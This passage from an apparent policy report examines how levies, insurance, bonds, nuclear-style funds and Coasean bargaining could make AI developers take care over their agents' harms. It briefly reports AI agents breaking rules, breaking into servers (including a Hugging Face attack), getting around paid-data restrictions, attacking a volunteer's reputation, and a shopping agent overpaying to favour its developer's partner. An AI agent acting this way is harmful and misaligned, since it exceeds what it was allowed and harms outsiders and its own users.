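It could then multiply an agent's use by its rate of bad behaviour. Suppose two agents each complete 10 million tasks a year, one breaks rules in 0.8% of them and the other in 50.9%, and the levy is ten cents per violation. Gray Swan measured these cheating rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. The first developer would owe $8,000 and the second $509,000. Much of that cheating harms customers, though, so a levy meant to protect outsiders would need a test of how often agents enter other people's systems.

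Current American proposals mostly address other problems. Faivre and Cen list Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock and Senator Mark Kelly's proposal that technology firms contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity data centres use. None of these charges appears to shrink when a developer makes its agents safer, so they would affect developers' care much as the flat levy does.

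Levies could still fund inspectors. Congress gave the federal centre that tests AI models no more than $10 million for 2026. Faivre and Cen also point out that tax bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes.

### A charge or a limit

A regulator could also limit risky activity directly. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares direct limits with levies when the regulator doesn't know how much it would cost firms to reduce the harm.

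Suppose each high-risk test does $1 million of expected harm to outsiders. With a levy of $1 million per test, developers run only the tests worth more than that, and the regulator doesn't need to know which those are. If the regulator instead capped tests at 100 when 300 were worth running, society would lose the benefit of the other 200.

Suppose the first 100 tests do little harm, but any more would overwhelm the people who defend computer networks and cause a disaster. A limit of 100 is close to ideal, however valuable the tests are. A levy is dangerous, because if the regulator sets it a little too low, developers might run 200 tests.

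Weitzman expresses this as a formula. Let *C* be how steeply the cost of preventing another unit of harm rises as firms prevent more, and *B* how steeply the benefit of preventing another unit falls. Let *σ²* measure the regulator's uncertainty about costs. Then, approximately:

*advantage of a charge over a limit = σ²(C − B) / 2C²*

A charge is better if *C* is larger than *B*, and a limit is better if *B* is larger. A regulator that knew the costs exactly could do equally well with either.

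A charge seems better suited to ordinary break-ins, since the hundredth probably does about as much damage as the first. For catastrophes, a limit is a better fit, such as the cap on the size of trials that Guerreiro and colleagues favour. Either way, the regulator must measure what developers are doing.

### Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides

In 1992, Sweden began charging operators of large boilers and other combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and acidify soil and water. A plant's emissions depend on temperature, air supply and other details of how it burns its fuel, so officials can't work them out from the fuel alone. The government therefore required operators to measure emissions continuously.

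Plants paid 40 kronor for each kilogram they emitted. The government returned almost all the money to them in proportion to the useful energy each produced. If plants emit an average of 200 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, a plant that produces 100 gigawatt-hours gets back about 800,000 kronor. If that plant emits 150 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, it pays 600,000 kronor and gains about 200,000. If it emits 250, it pays 1 million and loses about 200,000.

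*Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) reports that average NOx emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% within about three years under the charge. By 2007 they were 205 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, down from 407 in 1992. Total emissions from the plants covered stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year while their energy output rose by 77%, partly because Sweden extended the charge from about 200 plants to 400. The charge now covers plants that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours a year, according to the IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*.

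Each plant also had a legal limit on its emissions, and equipment was improving in other countries too, so the charge may not account for the whole reduction. But most plants cut their emissions well below their limits, which the limits alone gave them no reason to do.

About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because measurement let operators adjust a boiler and see at once how its emissions changed. Monitoring made up about 20% of the scheme's total cost. France introduced its own charge in 1990, at about 1% of the Swedish rate and without continuous measurement, and researchers found no effect on emissions.

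Sweden could set a high rate partly because the refund made plants less likely to oppose it. But refunds reward plants for producing more energy, so the charge does little to reduce output. They also discourage a plant from sharing its improvements, because its refund shrinks when other plants become cleaner.

The second drawback would matter more for AI, where developers could learn a lot from one another. The small number of large firms would also matter more. No owner in Sweden ever produced more than 12% of the energy covered, so an owner's refund hardly changed when it cut its emissions. A developer with 60% of the AI market would lose 60 cents of refund for every dollar it saved on the levy. In the running example, it would spend only $2 million on care.

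### What an AI equivalent would need

A pollution levy can be charged per kilogram of gas emitted, but accidents involving AI agents are too rare to be the basis for a similar levy. Attempts to enter other people's systems without permission would be a better measure. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, but each was evidence of what the agents were inclined to do. A regulator could count the attempts that a sandbox blocked and charge firms for dangerous behaviour before anyone was harmed.

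Developers would have to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents did, including in internal tests. Software would have to classify millions of actions, and inspectors would check a sample. They would also need to agree on what counts as an attempt. An agent that tries one stray password once shouldn't necessarily count the same as one that tries 10,000 passwords on the same server.

A refund would also need a measure of output. Power plants' output can be compared in gigawatt-hours, but counting agents' tasks would work less well because one task may take seconds and another a week. Revenue is easier to compare, but a developer earns none from testing an agent.

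Charging for one kind of harm can increase another. Some Swedish plants emitted more carbon monoxide and ammonia as they reduced nitrogen oxides, and Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner estimated that such side effects made up about 23% of the scheme's cost. Agents might shift in the same way. When Kouremetis gave them stricter rules, they shifted towards probing computers.

### How insurance and bonds affect care

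If the law made the developer in the running example strictly liable and required it to insure against the full $200 million, an insurer could do the regulator's job. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium would equal the levy at every level of care. Victims would get the money, and the insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

But an insurer charges only for what it expects to pay out. Under current American law, those payouts would probably cover too little of the financial harm to outsiders for the premium to make the developer take any care, so compulsory insurance would need stronger liability law alongside it.

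Insurance can even reduce care if the premium doesn't depend on how careful the developer is. A strictly liable developer with $150 million would spend $5 million on care without insurance, but nothing with full insurance at a fixed premium. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes how this could happen when an insurer puts two leading developers in the same price band although only one tests its models rigorously, so that the careful developer subsidises the careless one.

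As the memo explains, insurers can limit the problem by basing premiums on a firm's precautions and past accidents, making cover conditional on inspections, or leaving part of each loss with the firm. In the running example, a developer with a flat premium would spend $2 million on care if it had to pay the first $50 million of any loss, and $5 million if it had to pay the first $100 million. A start-up with $30 million could not pay either amount, so its insurer would have to rely on inspections and pricing.

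Agents also tend to fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops that use agents, and each shop has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million, and if the accidents are unrelated it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all the shops use the same model and a faulty update makes every agent cause such a loss, the insurer owes $1 billion at once.

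If every developer had to deposit a $100 million bond, even a start-up would have enough at stake to spend $5 million on care, provided victims could trace their losses and claim compensation. Texas used bonds to drive weak companies out of oil drilling, and bonds might similarly keep start-ups from releasing agents whose accidents they couldn't pay for.

Deposits can be expensive. If investors could earn 5 percentage points more a year elsewhere, tying up $100 million would cost them $5 million a year, as much as the precautions. A firm could instead pay an insurer to guarantee the bond, as most Texas drillers did. The insurer would demand repayment from the firm after an accident, so the firm would still have something to lose. But the guarantee might cost a careful start-up as much as a careless one if the insurer couldn't tell them apart.

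The government would also have to decide when to return the bond money. Anthropic took about eight months to find the January 2026 break-in, so a bond that expired when a test ended would not have helped that victim.

### What insurers cover now

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers sell it, and many are moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them.

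| Form | What it removes from a business's general liability policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage caused by products or completed work |

Verisk's definition covers any trained system that can create "content or responses", including code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That probably includes most AI agents.

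The insurer Berkley had already gone further in 2025, with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It removes coverage for claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity have filed their own exclusions with state regulators, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. In July a Verisk executive didn't know how many insurers were using the standard forms.

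These exclusions have limited bearing on the wholesaler's loss, because general liability policies mainly cover injury and damaged property, and the wholesaler lost a day's orders. A cyber or professional policy would be more likely to cover the shop for that. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most such policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. But exclusions are spreading to professional policies too, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

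Most companies have not bought AI-specific policies to replace excluded coverage, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Hinton also reports her finding that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. If so, the checklists insurers use to price cyber policies will be a poor guide to which firms' agents are safe.

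Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor the agents a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that monitors every action can base its prices on what agents do, which addresses the problem of hidden care. But $10 million is a twentieth of the loss in the running example, so Harbor would need much larger insurers behind it to cover such an accident. Its customers are also the firms that deploy agents, whereas most of the known break-ins happened inside the firms that develop them.

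Exclusions may make wealthy firms more careful, since they bear the loss themselves. A start-up with $30 million takes no care with or without an exclusion, but the exclusion removes the insurer that might have paid its victims.

### The nuclear model

Every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, but victims can claim from another fund. Congress created this system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 because it expected companies would not build nuclear power stations without a limit on their liability.

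A reactor's owner must accept responsibility for harm to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of its legal defences. It must also carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the harm exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. With a possible 5% surcharge, that brings the total available to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

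No American nuclear accident has yet exceeded the plant's own insurance. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors, liability would be limited to $47.8 billion.

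Sharing the cost of a large accident among reactor owners weakens each owner's incentive to prevent one. If one reactor did $10 billion of harm, its insurance would pay $500 million and the owners of all 95 reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay no more than the others. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to take care, but that loss does not depend on how much harm the plant's neighbours suffer.

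Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), point out that a liability cap also gives an owner too little reason to stop an accident from getting worse, since the owner pays nothing for harm above the cap. They treat the cap as a subsidy equal to what the owner would have to pay to insure against that harm. Estimates of the subsidy vary enormously.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
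|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell (1990) | $60m before Congress raised the cap in 1988, $21m after |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, correcting that study | $13.3m before, $2.3m after |
| Congressional Budget Office (2008) | About $600,000 |
| General Accounting Office (1975) | $317,000 to $403,000, in 2001 dollars |

Private insurance paid up to $160 million for an accident of any size, but Dubin and Rothwell assumed it paid nothing for accidents that exceeded this limit. The Congressional Budget Office based its figure on an accident that would cause $500 billion of damage and happen three times every 100 million years. That implies an expected loss of only $15,000 a year, so at least one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The anti-nuclear group NIRS, which reports the 1975 estimate, also cites a federal estimate of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars.

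Most of the uncertainty comes from the worst accidents. For one Canadian reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated the subsidy under ten combinations of expert opinion about how likely and how damaging such an accident would be. The results ranged from C$670,000 to C$208 million a year.

### Copying it for AI

The main reason to copy the system is that outsiders could count on being paid. The wholesaler wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and it wouldn't be left with nothing if a developer went bankrupt. Lawmakers would have to write the rules to cover purely financial losses.

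A shared fund would also give developers a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, though fear of tighter regulation probably motivated them at least as much as their shared fund did. AI developers now keep much of what they know about their models secret, but they might share more of it if each had to help pay for the others' accidents.

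But sharing costs equally would be a mistake. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the cost of a $200 million accident equally, each would pay about 17%. That is too little to give the developer in the running example a reason to spend anything on care. The fund would have to charge the developer at fault more, or charge riskier members more in advance.

The nuclear system also depends on licences. The government knows where every reactor is, inspects it and can shut it down, so weak cost incentives do less damage. Without similar licences for AI developers, it would be hard to make every start-up and open-weight developer join a fund. A fund also couldn't compensate a wholesaler that doesn't know an agent was involved.

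The case for a liability cap is weaker still. Investors have put enormous sums into AI without one. A cap would remove the incentive to prevent the largest disasters, and nobody can estimate their probability well enough to know how large a subsidy the cap would be. It could also be hard to repeal. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) notes that Congress meant the nuclear cap to help a new industry get started, not to subsidise it permanently. In 2024 Congress extended the system for another 40 years.

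## Bargaining between developers and those at risk

People at risk from an AI agent might not need a lawsuit, a levy or an insurance fund if they could make a deal with its developer beforehand. They could pay the developer to be more careful, or charge it for the risk. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, under ideal conditions, such deals would lead to the right amount of care no matter whom the law held liable, but he also explained why people often can't make them.

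### Coase's argument

Coase argued that protecting one side from harm imposes a loss on the other, so the question is which loss is larger. Stopping a factory's smoke, for example, helps the neighbours but hurts the factory. Similarly, an agent that gives up at every locked page spares website owners some trouble but is less useful to the shop that sent it.

His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means forgoing that payment. The herd is the same size under either rule. With four steers, the damage would be $10 a year and a fence would cost $9, so the two sides would do better with a fence.

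In the running example, raising spending on care from nothing to $5 million reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $16 million, a net gain of $11 million. Suppose bargaining costs nothing and the developer and the outsiders split any gain equally.

| Who holds the right | Care | Developer | Outsiders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer owes nothing, and nobody bargains | $0 | Pays nothing | Lose $20m | $20m |
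| Developer owes nothing, and outsiders pay it to take care | $5m | Gains $5.5m | Lose $14.5m | $9m |
| Developer must compensate outsiders in full | $5m | Pays $9m | Lose nothing | $9m |

Neither side would pay for more than $5 million of care. So the law doesn't affect the amount of care here, but it makes a difference of $14.5 million to each side.

Many people would object to outsiders paying a developer not to endanger them. Such payments also have a practical problem, because a developer might threaten to be careless in order to collect more. Coase recognised that the rancher in his example might enlarge his herd for this reason, but considered it a manoeuvre before the deal that wouldn't change the final outcome. That view seems too optimistic for AI, since the prospect of payment could also attract new developers.

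What people will pay for a right also depends on how rich they are, as Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. The Matplotlib volunteer might have demanded thousands of dollars to accept an agent's attack on his reputation, but he might not have been able to pay that much to prevent it.

### Why the deal may not happen

Coase recognized that bargaining has costs: finding the other side, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs.

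Suppose the agent in the running example threatens 1,000 outsiders, and a deal with them would gain $11 million before bargaining costs. If bargaining costs $20,000 per outsider, the total is $20 million, so there is no deal. If it costs $1,000 per outsider, the total is $1 million and the deal still gains $10 million. The deal is worth making only if bargaining costs less than $11,000 per outsider. If the developer already spends $2 million on care, a deal to raise that to $5 million gains only $3 million before bargaining costs, and the limit falls to $3,000 per outsider.

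The hardest part of bargaining may be checking that the developer keeps its side, because outsiders who paid for $5 million of precautions would have no easy way to see whether the developer had taken them.

Bargaining can fail even when it costs little, because one developer's care protects everyone at risk. That care saves each of the 1,000 outsiders $16,000 on average, and an equal share of its cost is $5,000. But someone who pays nothing gets the same protection as long as enough others pay. If fewer than 313 contribute, each contributor pays more than the average saving, and the deal fails.

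Giving outsiders the right to refuse creates a different problem, because some of them can block a deal by holding out for more money. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. The owners value their plots at $8 million in total and the townspeople would pay $10 million, but owners who hold out for a bigger share of the $2 million gain can prevent the sale. A developer that needed 1,000 people's consent would be in the same position. Suppose its agent is worth $12 million, and care and compensation come to $5 million and $4 million, leaving a gain of $3 million. Two people who each demanded $2 million for their consent could keep the agent off the market.

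Bargaining is more promising where a few identifiable firms bear much of the risk. Suppose 50 hosting companies and software registries would suffer half of the harm. Spending $5 million on care would save them $8 million. Bargaining would cost them $20,000 each, or $1 million in total, so they would gain $2 million by paying for the care themselves. The other 950 outsiders would be protected for free. Hugging Face could plausibly have belonged to such a group, but the owners of the 15 systems that ran the harmful package in Anthropic's test could not have, since nobody could have named them in advance.

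### Permission first or payment afterwards

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two main ways the law can protect a right once it has assigned that right to someone. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take the right must first buy it from the owner at a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the owner's consent but must pay an amount that a court or another public body sets.

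| What the agent does | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a website | The owner can turn the agent away or name a price | The agent can read the pages, and its operator pays for the load on the site |
| Breaks into a server | Nobody may enter without consent, and the penalties are high enough to stop people treating them as a fee | The developer or deployer pays for the clean-up and lost business |

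Calabresi and Melamed think accidents need a liability rule because negotiating with every possible victim beforehand would be far too expensive. Drivers can't buy permission from each pedestrian they might hit.

A break-in at a chosen target is different because the firm using the agent knows who the victim would be and could bargain with them first. Suppose the wholesaler's price list is worth $80,000 to the furniture shop, and taking it costs the wholesaler $50,000. If the shop only has to pay for the damage, it gains $30,000 by letting its agent take the list. A property rule requires the shop to ask to buy the list instead, and lets the wholesaler refuse for reasons that a court might undervalue, such as not wanting a rival to see its prices.

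The developer's position is less clear. It didn't choose the wholesaler as a target, so the break-in may be an accident from its point of view, though for the wholesaler it was closer to a burglary. It would make sense to forbid sending an agent into a locked system on purpose, and to make developers pay for break-ins that happen anyway.

The threat of a court award also gives victims bargaining power after an accident. Calabresi and Melamed note that settlements happen largely because a court would otherwise set the damages. Hugging Face could ask OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing, but OpenAI had little reason to agree because Hugging Face had a weak claim to compensation under American law.

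### Charging for access to websites

Web access is the best place to look for this sort of bargaining, because an agent or crawler (a program that collects pages in bulk, often to train AI models or answer questions) has to request a page before it gets one.

Crawlers can be expensive for the sites they visit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near its readers, but crawlers also read obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to fetch from its main data centres. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said in 2024 that one crawler had cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth in a month.

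These sums are too small to justify much negotiation. If a page costs a site a tenth of a cent to serve and is worth one cent to a crawler's operator, both sides can gain from a sale, but negotiating it by email would cost more than they gain. In July 2025 Cloudflare began a private trial of pay-per-crawl, which automates the sale. The site owner sets a price per request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare checks the crawler's identity and replies with the price. The crawler can repeat the request with an offer to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner.

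Site owners can also publish terms that software can read. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, lets them ask for a fee each time a crawler collects a page or an AI system uses it in an answer. By December 2025 more than 1,500 organisations had endorsed the standard, which shows that site owners want to be paid but doesn't show that developers are paying.

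Ordinary contracts provide better evidence of payment. Wikimedia sells companies a fast, reliable feed of its articles, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its customers. Coase would predict such deals between one large site and a few big buyers when the service suits both sides, but a small wholesaler has much less to offer.

All these systems depend on agents identifying themselves. Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should avoid. They can write rules for all crawlers, but to single one out they need its name, and crawlers can ignore the rules. According to Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta's Muse assistant gave Amazon no name to put in the file. Most products in the AI Agent Index published no identifiers either.

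In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest linking each agent to a person or company responsible for it, much as number plates link cars to their owners. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private unless someone was harmed. A security breach could still expose it, and less anonymity might discourage whistleblowers. Such a system could have saved the wholesaler months of tracing the shop's agent, although an agent could still hide its identity by working through other people's machines.

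A posted price could prevent some break-ins by giving agents a legitimate way to get data. If the wholesaler sold its price list for $200, the shop's agent could buy it. But a posted price only helps if agents comply with it, and the models in Anthropic's October disclosure got around restrictions on data that the owners were already offering for a fee.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are fighting in court over who has the right to refuse an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In a complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. Amazon sued that November. In March 2026 it won a temporary order against Comet, as reported in Bloomberg Law's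 *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out that order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the hacking law. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges considered the assistant a tool, not a person, and concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

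The judges also thought the order would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10.

The ruling makes the hacking law less useful to outsiders. By the same reasoning, the furniture shop, rather than the developer, accessed the wholesaler's server, and the shopkeeper never intended a break-in. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with Ramakrishnan's suggestion that an agent could itself violate the Act. But the court was reviewing a temporary order, and courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts websites from its developer's servers. OpenAI could hardly use the ruling to blame a customer for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was running the agents itself.

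Amazon can still rely on its contracts with shoppers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling leaves contract, tort and intellectual property claims open, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see their passwords. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

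Coase's theory seems to predict a deal between Amazon and Perplexity, because there are only two companies and each knows who the other is. If Comet's access is worth more to Perplexity and its users than it costs Amazon, they should agree on terms, and the law should affect only who pays. One reason they haven't may be that the law is still unclear, and Coase thought people couldn't trade rights until the law had settled who held them. Amazon may also worry that any price it accepts from Perplexity will become the price for Google and OpenAI.

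If Amazon wins on its contract claim, a court order keeping Perplexity out would let Amazon refuse access or set a price for it, while damages alone would let Perplexity continue and pay. Neither remedy would do much for the wholesaler, which has no contract with the shop and can't afford engineers like Amazon's.

### Contracts between developers and their customers

Developers bargain with the firms that deploy their agents, and their contracts often include indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses if someone sues it. Leading developers typically promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over what a model produces. Customers typically promise to cover the developer if the customer's misuse leads to a claim. Developers' usage policies also forbid hacking and other harmful uses, and let the developer cut off customers who break these rules.

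As in Tsoy's model, these terms divide liability between firms without adding to it, so they give outsiders nothing unless someone is already liable to them. Suppose the developer agrees to reimburse the shop's losses up to $12,000, the amount the shop pays for its agent each year. If a court orders the shop to pay the wholesaler $50,000, the developer pays $12,000 of it and the shop pays $38,000. If the wholesaler has no legal claim because its loss is purely financial, neither company pays anything.

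The developer's usage policy doesn't help the wholesaler much either. The shop may have broken it by letting its agent use a stray password, but the wholesaler is not a party to the policy and normally can't enforce it. The developer can enforce it, but would lose a customer by doing so.

A developer could publicly promise to compensate any outsider its agents harm. One promise would cover everyone, including people the developer could never have found and negotiated with. The developer's willingness to make the promise would also be a good test of whether it really expects few accidents.

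### Letting AI agents do the bargaining

Some people expect AI to make bargaining much easier. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued in the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal AI agents could negotiate for people over harms that are too small or scattered for anyone to bargain over today. Economists made a similar case in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), though they warned that a flood of easily made offers could congest markets.

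AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of negotiating. In the running example, a deal would produce a gain of $11 million. If the $200 million loss would fall on two million people, the deal is worthwhile only if negotiating it costs each of them less than $5.50. A lawyer would charge more than that, but an AI agent might do it for $1 per person, which would leave $9 million of the gain.

Even when negotiation is easy, people can still let others pay, and an agent that served its user well would often advise this. Chan and colleagues discuss tools for making agents' commitments binding, which might help. For example, everyone's agent could promise to pay $5 on condition that 1.5 million others did too. But people would still prefer to be among the half million who paid nothing. If the deal required everyone to join, a single person could block it by refusing.

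The agent also might not act in its user's interest. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the agent's developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human agent who did this would break a legal duty of loyalty. The conflict of interest would be much worse if someone used an agent built by OpenAI to negotiate with OpenAI over how carefully it tests its agents.

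Agents can also exceed their instructions. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 personally. A software agent has no money, so the law would have to decide whether a person is bound when their agent accepts a few dollars for a risk that the person would have refused.

### Harms beyond any bargain

Making negotiation easier can't help people who don't know they are at risk, or people the developer can't identify. Nobody could have negotiated on behalf of the person who might have matched the false tip to Philadelphia police. Victims who never notice a break-in also can't tell whether a developer has kept its side of a deal.

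Bargaining over the risk of a catastrophe also fails because a developer would need consent from everyone who might die, including children and people who would refuse at any price, and couldn't compensate the dead afterwards.

Some deals would also harm people who weren't part of them. Hugging Face could sell a developer permission to test agents on its servers, but the tests would also put Hugging Face users' private files at risk. Calabresi and Melamed argue that it can be best to forbid a sale that would hurt many others who can't practically bargain for themselves.
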